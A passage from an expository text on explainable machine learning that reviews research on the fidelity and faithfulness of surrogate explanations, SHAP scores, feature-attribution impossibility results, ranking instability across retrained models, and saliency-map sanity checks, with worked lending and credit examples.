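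The argument is sound if the surrogate gives the same output as the black box on every possible input. The lender could then replace the black box with the surrogate without changing any decision. But the surrogate still might not describe how the black box works, as with the add-and-carry program and the modular addition network.

In practice, people measure fidelity on records like those the model normally receives, and a perfect score on such records doesn't show that the explanation gives the model's real reasons. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features that are always equal: x₁, which users want the model to rely on, and x₂, which they consider off limits, such as race. The black box outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0. They agree on every record that occurs, so fidelity is 100%, but users can't tell from the explanation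 that the model relies on x₂. The two would disagree on a record with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, but the data contain no such record.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general result for features that are only roughly interchangeable. Let L(E, B) be the share of records on which the best available explanation E disagrees with the black box B. Let ε_R be the share on which B disagrees with the best model that avoids the forbidden features. And let ε_A be the fidelity lost when an explanation of that second model must look acceptable to users. Then there is an acceptable-looking explanation that disagrees with B on at most

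L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A

of the records. The proof adds up disagreements. If the explanation rarely differs from the acceptable model, and the acceptable model rarely differs from B, then the explanation can't differ from B very often.

Suppose the lender's model used only the postcode, and users objected to postcodes but not to incomes. The income rule disagrees with the model on 2% of applicants, so ε_R is 0.02. Both rules are simple enough to serve as their own explanations, so the other two terms are zero. The theorem then guarantees an innocent-looking explanation with at least 96% fidelity, and the income rule has 98%. The theorem doesn't establish how often an ordinary explanation method would choose the income rule.

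Rudin is also right that an imperfect surrogate must be wrong somewhere. At 98% fidelity, the postcode rule gives the wrong decision for 20 people, and nothing in the rule identifies them. But an explanation of a single decision can still be correct. In a decision tree with a thousand leaves, the few conditions on one applicant's path explain that applicant's result exactly, even though they leave out almost all of the tree. Defenders of surrogates also reply that every useful model simplifies. Simplification can be harmless, but the postcode rule uses the wrong feature and is no simpler than the income rule.

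### Law students and a misleading explanation

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such explanations mislead people. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009. First they asked 47 law students which of the 37 features in the data a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit a new crime. The students objected most to race and gender. They most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

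The researchers then built a model to be untrustworthy by the students' own standards. It used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted most. Because the model was a readable set of rules, the researchers could show it directly to some students and find out what they thought of it. The researchers also prepared three explanations of the model, all with similar fidelity on held-out records.

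In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court-appearance record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both pairs of features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
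| Explanation with neither pair | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted pair | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

With only about ten students in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between roughly one in ten and seven or more in ten is too large to attribute to chance. The students' written reasons also suggest that their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, even though they had been warned that the explanations were correlational, not causal.

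This warning didn't help much, perhaps because it gave the students nothing to check. In a small follow-up, six other students could ask for different explanations of the same model, such as one that separated its predictions by race or gender. Only one of them trusted the model. Six students are too few to show that interactive explanations work, but the result makes sense, because users can ask about race when an explanation leaves it out, as long as they know to ask.

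The experiment used law students and a deliberately bad model, so it doesn't measure how often judges or loan officers are misled in practice. But it does show that an explanation with 98% fidelity can reverse most readers' verdict on a model. People can also exploit this by choosing explanations that hide what a model relies on.

### Tests against models with known workings

We usually can't check an explanation of a real black box against how the model actually works. Researchers therefore test explanation methods on models whose workings they can read exactly.

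Besides using synthetic formulas, Carmichael and Scheirer trained models on real data about house prices, reoffending, credit and handwritten digits. Each model's output was the sum of separate parts, each using only some of the features, so they could calculate the true contributions. They compared these with the explanations using cosine distance, which is 0 when the two sets point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated.

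On the three tabular datasets, SHAP's average error was between 0.000 and 0.003. LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949, with the worst result on the credit data. So SHAP can recover a model's contributions almost perfectly when the model suits it. These models suited it because they had fewer and simpler interactions than a typical neural network.

Carmichael and Scheirer also asked whether the explanations that best predicted a model's output were the ones with the right contributions, which is close to asking whether fidelity is a good guide to faithfulness. The rank correlation between the two was 1.0 for a neural network trained on the reoffending data, but 0.35 for one trained on house prices and 0.2 for an additive model of credit. Matching the output was therefore a good guide in only one of these cases, and a user with a real black box wouldn't know which case applied.

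Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang, in *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, ran a harder test on small neural networks. Each unit in these networks outputs its weighted sum if that is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise. For a given applicant, the network is equivalent to a single linear formula determined by which units are on. The same formula holds exactly across the region of inputs that switch on the same units. A simple network may have a dozen such regions, and a complex one hundreds.

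In networks trained on the German credit data, the top five features from LIME and SHAP matched the top five from the exact formula steadily less as the number of regions in the network grew. With 634 regions, each method put fewer than one of the five features in the right position on average. LIME and SHAP also agreed less with each other. A score for how often they agreed on a top feature, its position and its sign fell from 0.82 with 11 regions to 0.24 with 634.

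I wouldn't treat those last figures as typical. The networks began to overfit at around 150 regions, so a sensible developer would not have deployed the most complex ones. The exact formula also describes the network only within one region, which may be tiny, while LIME and SHAP query the network well outside it. Some of the disagreement may therefore arise because LIME and SHAP cover a wider range of inputs.

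But the results also varied among more reasonable models. On the German credit data, the LIME and SHAP rankings each had a rank correlation of about 0.87 with the exact ranking for a suitably simple network. For GAMI-Net, a type of network designed to be readable, the correlations on the same data were 0.39 for LIME and 0.34 for SHAP. Neither method was consistently better across the ten datasets.

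Work from 2025 describes a flaw it calls explanatory inversion, in which an explanation rationalises backwards from the output instead of following the route from inputs to output. In the lender's case, a method that looks for what approved applicants share will find prosperous postcodes, but a method that changes the postcode on an application will show that the decision stays the same.

Inversion Quantification estimates how much an explanation relies on the output and departs from the true relationship between inputs and output. In tests on synthetic tables, images and text, LIME and SHAP were both prone to inversion, especially when the data contained spurious correlations. Both methods change inputs and then turn the resulting outputs into scores by fitting or averaging, which doesn't guarantee that changing a high-scoring feature will change the output.

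The proposed remedy, Reproduce-by-Poking, perturbs the inputs again after the explanation method has run, to test whether the model responds as the explanation implies. The researchers prove that this reduces inversion by their own measure. Such a check would immediately expose the postcode rule in the lender's model. ProPublica and Rudin and colleagues could not have used it on COMPAS, because they had scores for past defendants but could not submit new cases.

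## Can feature scores mislead when they are computed exactly?

Some of the errors described so far came from sampling and would shrink with more samples. A model with two yes-or-no features has only four possible inputs, so anyone can calculate its SHAP scores exactly by hand. But even then, the score for the one feature that determines the output can be zero.

### A decisive feature that scores zero

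*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows this with a small regression tree, a decision tree that outputs numbers. The paper's example is abstract, but suppose the tree adjusts a standard credit limit, in thousands of pounds. The feature x₁ is 1 for existing customers and 0 for new ones, and x₂ is 1 for people with a steady job.

| x₁ (existing customer) | x₂ (steady job) | Adjustment |
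|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every existing customer gets an extra £1,000, and having a steady job matters only for new customers. All four combinations of customer status and job status are equally common. We want to explain the output for an existing customer with a steady job, (1,1).

SHAP starts from the average output when we know only some of the features:

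- v(∅) = (−1/2 + 3/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4
- v({x₁}) = (1 + 1)/2 = 1
- v({x₂}) = (3/2 + 1)/2 = 5/4
- v({x₁, x₂}) = 1

Averaging over the two orders of revealing the features gives

φ₁ = ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 1/8 − 1/8 = 0

φ₂ = ½(5/4 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4 + 0 = 1/4

This customer could lose the job and keep the same limit, and would have a limit £500 higher as a new customer with the same job. But a customer who saw these scores would probably conclude that being an existing customer made no difference and that the job added £250. The score for x₁ is zero because it averages two effects that cancel. Learning that someone is an existing customer raises the expected adjustment if we know nothing else, and lowers it if we already know about the job.

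*Explainability is Not a Game* gives an example in which a college uses three features to predict how many extracurricular activities a student takes part in. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. For an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences, honours status scores 0, the urban household scores 1/12 and the field of study scores −1/2. So the field of study has the largest score in absolute value, even though it can't change this student's prediction.

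The problem can also occur in models without the sudden jumps of a decision tree. Létoffé and colleagues construct a model whose output varies continuously, with a limit on how fast it can change, and the decisive feature again scores zero. They chose all these models to produce the effect, so the examples prove that exact scores can mislead in this way, but not that they often do so in models trained on real data.

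### Scores based on what guarantees the output

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva don't blame Shapley's rule for dividing a payoff. They blame the payoff that SHAP asks it to divide, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) makes the same diagnosis. Their corrected scores keep the rule but replace the average output with a yes-or-no test:

vₐ(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise.

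In the credit-limit tree, x₁ alone guarantees the output for (1,1) and x₂ alone does not. So vₐ is 1 for {x₁} and {x₁, x₂}, and 0 for {x₂} and the empty set. The same averaging over two orders now gives

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

These researchers call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the output, meaning that dropping any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. The corrected score is zero for every irrelevant feature and no others, so the mistake in the credit-limit example can't recur.

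The correction discards information about the size of each feature's effect, though. Suppose a model outputs 100x₁ + 0.01x₂ and we want to explain its output at (1,1). Neither feature alone guarantees the exact output, so each gets a corrected score of 1/2, even though x₁ has ten thousand times the effect. The definition allows for a tolerance, and if we ignore differences below 0.1, the scores become 1 and 0. These scores seem more sensible, but they depend on the tolerance we choose. The problem is less serious when the output is a plain approval or refusal, because it either changes or doesn't.

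Corrected scores are also hard to calculate. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so no known method is fast in every case. Any score that is zero for irrelevant features, and only for those, is therefore also hard to compute. For some kinds of model, a program can quickly check whether a set of features guarantees the output. For the rest, a tool called nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs, and accepts a set if no record in the sample contradicts it. A small sample may miss records that contradict the set.

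Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 datasets, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. The average similarity was below 0.5 on eight of the datasets and zero for images of handwritten digits. Their conclusion that the two sets of results have essentially no correlation is overstated, since the average was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers. A low similarity does not show which ranking is better, but it suggests that the choice of payoff affects ordinary models as well as specially constructed ones.

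### What SHAP promises

Someone could defend SHAP by saying that it is meant to divide the difference between the output and the average output among the features, not to find what guarantees the output. In the credit-limit example, this difference is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. All of it goes to x₂ because knowing the job raises the expected adjustment from £750 to £1,250, while knowing the customer's status raises it in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), a report by critics of SHAP, records a similar objection, that scores and relevance may be two different measures of importance.

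The critics answer that people have justified Shapley scores with much stronger promises. They quote an earlier interpretation in which a feature with "no influence" on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. The disagreement depends partly on what "the prediction" means. If it means the model's behaviour in general, x₂ has an influence because it matters for new customers, but if it means this customer's result, x₂ has none and should have scored zero. The zero for x₁ doesn't break the promise, which is only that features without influence score zero, not that features scoring zero lack influence.

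The defence is right about the mathematics, and the SHAP scores correctly measure what their formula defines. It is less helpful to the customer, who sees a bar chart of "importance" and has no reason to think of averages over new customers.

### Simulating a missing feature

The features in the credit-limit example were independent, so there was only one sensible way to average over an unknown feature. When features are correlated, there are two. The conditional approach draws the unknown values from people who share the known values. The marginal approach, also called interventional, ignores the correlation and draws them from everyone.

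The lender from the previous section shows the difference. Its model approves anyone with an income of at least £30,000 and never uses the postcode, but 590 of the 600 applicants in prosperous postcodes have incomes that high. The example here is an approved applicant from a prosperous postcode.

| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, nothing known | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average output, income known | 1 | 1 |
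| Average output, postcode known | 0.983 | 0.6 |
| Average output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP score for income | 0.208 | 0.4 |
| SHAP score for postcode | 0.192 | 0 |

The model doesn't use the postcode, but conditional SHAP gives it almost half of the credit. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) explains why this doesn't violate the rule that an unused feature scores zero. The rule covers only features that never change the payoff v, and learning the postcode changes v. So the score measures how learning the postcode changes the decision we expect, whether or not the model uses it.

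Marginal SHAP avoids this mistake, but it tests the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur. Suppose two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1, equally often, and a model outputs 11x₁ − 10x₂. On every real record, this is the same as outputting x₁. For the record (1,1), conditional SHAP gives each feature a score of 1/4, while marginal SHAP gives x₁ a score of 5.5 and x₂ a score of −5. The marginal scores correctly reflect the formula's outputs of 11 for (1,0) and −10 for (0,1), but those records never occur, so the scores are a poor guide to how the model behaves on real ones.

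Researchers disagree about which approach to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favoured the marginal approach for almost all uses because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional approach for risk management because testing the model on unrealistic inputs can produce implausibly large scores.

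Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on US health survey data to predict death within five years, and left out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it is correlated with features such as waist size. They suggest this could help detect a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive feature. It could, but in the lender's case an investigator can't tell from the postcode's score of 0.192 whether the model uses the postcode or only something correlated with it.

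Their second experiment used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They took each applicant's highest-ranked features and set them to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. This result is almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average. Still, that change may be what a refused applicant needs to know.

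The third experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a Lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 true causes than ranking them by marginal scores. Conditional scores spread credit across correlated genes, which helps when the goal is to find the true causes rather than the genes the model picked. When both models were given marginal scores, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes during training also recovered more true causes than Lasso.

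Under either approach, a SHAP score is not evidence that a feature is connected with the real outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes "suppressor" features, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose recorded income is regular pay plus a one-off bonus, and only regular pay predicts repayment. A good model would subtract the bonus from the income. Both versions of SHAP would then generally give the bonus a non-zero score. This correctly reflects the model's use of the bonus, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that bonuses affect repayment.

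People who use SHAP may not know which version they have. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, which is SHAP for tree-based models, default to the marginal approach, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Some versions treat every missing feature as independent of all the others, which produces even more unrealistic inputs. In a study of analysts, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), participants rated this last approach the clearest, so asking users which explanation they prefer isn't a reliable way to choose a version.

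### What a score leaves open about nearby inputs

Even when the way of handling missing features is fixed, a feature's score may not show whether the output would rise or fall if that feature changed. Two invented models illustrate this. Both use only income, which has five equally common levels.

| Income level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
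| Output of model B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both models have an average output of 1, and both output 2 for an applicant at income level 3. SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the output and the average, and income is the only feature, so it gets a score of 1 in both models. But if the applicant's income rose to level 4, model A's output would rise to 3 and model B's would fall to 0.

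*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), proves a general theorem about this kind of ambiguity. The theorem applies to attribution methods whose scores are complete and linear. Complete here means that the scores add up to the output minus the baseline average. Linear means that if we add two models together, we can add their scores too. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input.

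The theorem also assumes that the set of possible models is moderately rich, meaning that it includes models that behave differently near the case in question and offset that difference elsewhere, as A and B do. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, using the scores to infer how the model behaves near the case can be no better than guessing. The two income models have the same score, so anyone who sees only the score has to treat them alike. If they answer "a higher income would help" with probability p, they are right about model A with probability p and about model B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the score and tossed a biased coin.

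The result covers several common uses of feature scores, including deciding whether a model relies on a spurious feature and advising people how to get a different decision. However, it is a worst-case result, so it shows that scores are useless for these tasks on some models in the set, but not how often that happens with the networks people train in practice.

It also doesn't rule out several ways of predicting the effect of a change. If we know the model is linear, we can usually work out its coefficients from marginal SHAP scores and predict the effect of any change. For tiny changes to a smooth model, the gradient (the slope of the output at that point) gives the direction of the effect. For larger changes, someone with access to the model can query it repeatedly. Bilodeau and his co-authors recommend defining the task first, because direct queries can then do better than more complicated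 attribution methods. For the applicant at level 3, one query at level 4 would be enough.

### Disagreement between explanations

The choices described above affect how well explanations agree. In 2022 Krishna and co-authors named the lack of agreement the disagreement problem. Hwang and colleagues describe the Krishna study as measuring how far different explanation methods diverge on the same model and case. It compared the parts of an explanation that people tend to read, such as the top features and their order. The earlier comparison of LIME and SHAP on German credit networks was a test of the same kind.

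Two methods can give different scores without either being wrong. Conditional and marginal SHAP gave the lender's postcode feature scores of 0.192 and 0, and both calculations were correct. Conflicting scores from a single method are harder to explain away, and more recent work has concentrated on them.

Hwang and colleagues compared the disagreement between repeated SHAP runs with the effect of retraining the model. They changed one source of randomness at a time, either retraining the model with a new random seed or drawing new background records for SHAP.

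On the two smaller datasets, with 392 and 988 records, retraining generally caused more disagreement than the choice of background records did. The reverse was true on the two larger ones, with about 45,000 records each, probably because more data leaves less room for retrained models to differ. So a bank with a large dataset may gain more from using additional background records than from stabilising its training procedure.

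They found unstable explanations even when the model was highly confident in its prediction. They also warn that the usual measure of distance between two lists of scores can hide this instability. If the top two features score 0.101 and 0.100 in one run and 0.100 and 0.101 in the next, the distance between the lists is only about 0.0014, even though a different feature now ranks as the "main reason" for the prediction.

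Similar instability appears in neural networks that read heart traces. *Signal or noise?* (2026) compared networks that differed only in their random seed. All were accurate, but the correlation between their attributions averaged only 0.52. Even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, a simple task in which few parts of the trace should matter, the correlation was only 0.57.

### Why equally good models can't share one ranking

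Retraining can change an explanation without making it wrong, because the new model may work differently. This follows from the Rashomon effect, in which many equally accurate models reach their outputs in different ways. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) use this effect to prove that no ranking of correlated features can have three desirable properties at once.

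They define the properties as follows:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model in the set.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair of features.

"Faithful" here refers only to the order of the scores, assuming that the scores themselves describe the model. In the Bilodeau theorem, "complete" meant that the scores add up, but here it has an unrelated meaning.

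When two equally good models order a pair of correlated features differently, no feature ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models. Suppose feature j scores higher than k in model f, but lower than k in model f′. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, and a stable ranking has to put the same one first for both models. Putting j first is unfaithful to f′, and putting k first is unfaithful to f.

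The argument requires only that two such models exist, so it isn't limited to SHAP or to a particular kind of model. Such a pair is easy to construct when features are interchangeable. Suppose income and postcode predict repayment equally well and are correlated with all other features in the same way. Swapping their roles in a model that relies more on income produces an equally accurate model that relies more on postcode. Caraker and colleagues also show that switching to conditional SHAP doesn't avoid the problem when the features have equal causal effects.

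The theorem is easy to prove because it sets a strict requirement, that a single ranking be true of models that really differ. The researchers say their result is not a criticism of SHAP, which calculates the correct values for each model. But the result does count against the common practice of training one model, ranking its features, and presenting the ranking as a fact about the world.

In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68%. They consider this a low estimate, since the survey had only 32% power to detect instability at its 10% threshold. In a breast cancer dataset, the order of one pair of features differed between two separately trained models 48% of the time, almost the 50% expected by chance.

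### Boosted trees and averaging

Gradient boosting, a popular method for tabular data, makes the problem worse because it builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the previous ones. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how this gives one feature most of the credit when another carries nearly the same information. The first tree has to split on one of the two, and tiny numerical differences decide which, though the other would have served just as well. This split changes the remaining errors in a way that slightly favours the same feature in later trees, and the advantage builds up over many trees.

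They tested this explanation with groups of five features built to be equally important. In a single boosted model, credit became more concentrated on one feature as they added trees. When they split the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the scores, the concentration didn't grow. A very large single model, with about 15,000 trees, gave the least reproducible rankings of all the approaches they tried.

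*The Attribution Impossibility* also predicts the size of the effect. If the correlation between two features is ρ, the first one chosen should get 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, or 5.3 times as much at a correlation of 0.9. In experiments, the ratio between the numbers of splits on the two features ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. The formula therefore greatly overstates the effect, but the proof of the impossibility doesn't rely on it.

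The proposed remedy is to train many models independently and average their scores, a method the researchers call DASH. It gives up completeness: if two features remain too close to separate, DASH reports a tie. The number of models needed to separate a pair is about

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²,

where Δ is the true average gap between their scores and σ is how much that gap varies from model to model. A gap half the size of the variation requires 11 models, and one a tenth of the size requires 271. If the features are truly equal, no number of models will separate them, and a tie is the right answer.

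On the breast cancer data, averaging with DASH raised a measure of ranking stability from 0.376 for the best single model to 0.925. Retraining with different seeds and averaging the results reached about 0.86, so most of the gain came from using independent models, and less from DASH's more elaborate way of choosing them. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the gain was much smaller, from 0.958 to about 0.977, and simple averaging did as well as DASH.

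The average also depends on which models go into it and how often each one counts. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) discusses trees that look different but give the same output for every input. Such duplicates can make up a significant fraction of the equally good trees for a dataset. Counting each duplicate separately distorts the average feature importance because it gives extra weight to functions that many trees represent.

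Averaging feature scores over many models changes what the explanation describes. A scientist who wants to know which genes to study has good reason to average, because the choice of any one model is arbitrary. But an applicant who was refused a loan needs an explanation of the particular model that made the decision. If the lender's model uses only income, but equally accurate models often use the postcode, the averaged scores for the two could be equal. That would accurately describe the range of models the lender might have trained, even though the postcode had no effect on this applicant's refusal.

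## Do heat maps show what an image model used?

Heat maps for image models, or saliency maps, usually come from the network's own weights, whereas LIME and SHAP, in their general forms, query the model from outside. A program traces the output back through the network, scores each pixel or patch, and colours the picture by score. These scores are still feature attributions, so heat maps are a good test of whether access to a model's internals is enough to make attributions faithful.

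### How the maps work

Let S(x) be a network's score for a class, such as "horse", on an image x. The simplest map shows the gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ for each pixel i, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

A gradient can be zero even though the feature matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises until x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0 because a small change in x has no effect on the output. But lowering x to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0.

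Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual image:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and for the baseline. But each score depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is a black image, the first factor is zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel scores zero even when the model relies on it.

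Integrated gradients can also disagree with Shapley's rule when both use the same baseline. For a model that outputs the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first feature, while Shapley's rule gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. This layer produces a set of small grids, and each grid Aᵏ records how strongly one internal feature responds at each position in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the Z positions in each grid to get a weight, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive values:

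wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, and map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ).

If two internal features have weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and respond with strengths 4 and 5 at some position, the Grad-CAM map's value there is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. Grad-CAM maps are smoother than those from integrated gradients, but *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) points out that Grad-CAM can also miss a relevant feature where the output has levelled off.

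Two networks that give the same output for every input also have the same gradients, even if they compute that output differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the scores then don't depend on incidental details of the network. But it also means that gradients and integrated gradients can't show which steps a network took. Anyone could estimate the gradients for a 100 × 100 image with about 10,000 queries, by changing one pixel at a time, so access to the weights mainly saves time.

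Grad-CAM uses information that queries can't supply, but its map shows only where the influential internal features responded, not what they represent or how the network computed them. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, similarly write that a saliency map may reveal sensitivity without explaining the mechanism.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to an input, but people who ask which inputs matter usually want to know what would happen if a feature were absent. The gradient predicts this only if the model is roughly linear over such a large change, and standard training does not encourage this.

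### Randomising the network

A heat map that outlines the bird in a photograph can look convincing without showing what the network used. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, would outline the bird too, and it doesn't use the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether the maps change when the network does.

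The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output end and working back to the input, and compared the heat maps at each stage with the originals. One of the networks was Inception v3, a large image classifier, which was randomised in 17 stages. The second test trained a network to memorise shuffled training labels. The network got more than 95% of them right but did no better than chance on new images. A method that explains what a network has learned should produce very different maps in both tests.

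Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. In the first test, the maps from both failed methods hardly changed, even when every weight was random.

Integrated gradients fell in between. The correlation between the old and new scores dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But when the researchers ignored the plus and minus signs, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages. The outline remains because the formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture stays visible in the map whatever the gradients are.

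Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the test's results depend on the task. If an image contains a single handwritten digit on a blank background, the correct map highlights the digit, and a random network's map may do so too because there is nothing else to highlight. They designed tasks without this problem. In one, each image paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. With both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, the trained network's map highlighted the espresso and the random network's map highlighted both objects.

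Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that the test gives noise high scores. A map of random dots explains nothing, but it scores very well because it changes completely every time. They also point out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, a faithful map should leave the grass unmarked both before and after the randomisation. This second objection doesn't explain why guided backpropagation's maps stayed similar when every layer was random, although the choice of task might.

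Binder and colleagues also covered parts of images with blurred patches to see which regions affected the output. Guided backpropagation identified these regions substantially better than plain gradients or integrated gradients, whereas the randomisation test had ranked it below them. The randomisation test itself gave a different ranking on X-rays of collapsed lungs. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) found that guided backpropagation passed the test and plain gradients failed it, when passing required the random network's map to differ from the original as much as the maps of two different patients do.

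So a method can fail the check even if its maps depend on the model, and a method that passes may still misrepresent the model. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that a map which doesn't depend on the model can't explain it. Researchers continue to use the check on new methods, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

### The horse classifier

Heat maps have exposed real faults. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses very accurately.

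The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the parts of the model that produced it and passes the shares back, stage by stage, to the pixels. The neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector model's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained text crediting the picture's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

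They then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" output but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". Compared with the heat map, these edits are much stronger evidence that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag, but without the map the researchers might never have thought to try them.

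The tag was easy to spot because it was small and anyone could recognise it as irrelevant. The neural network had a less obvious fault, which was that it identified aeroplanes partly from the padding the researchers had added to make the pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers missed the fault when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only after a program sorted the maps into groups. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed considerably.

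### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well heat maps reveal false cues. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as the false cue in every training image of one class. In a set of hand X-rays used to estimate age, for example, every image of a child who had not reached puberty got a tag reading "MGH". They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

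To check what each model had learned, they added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

They then made heat maps of images with a tag and compared them with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table gives the average similarity, where identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0.

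| Images and model | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, normal model | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays, model relies on tag | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee X-rays, normal model | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
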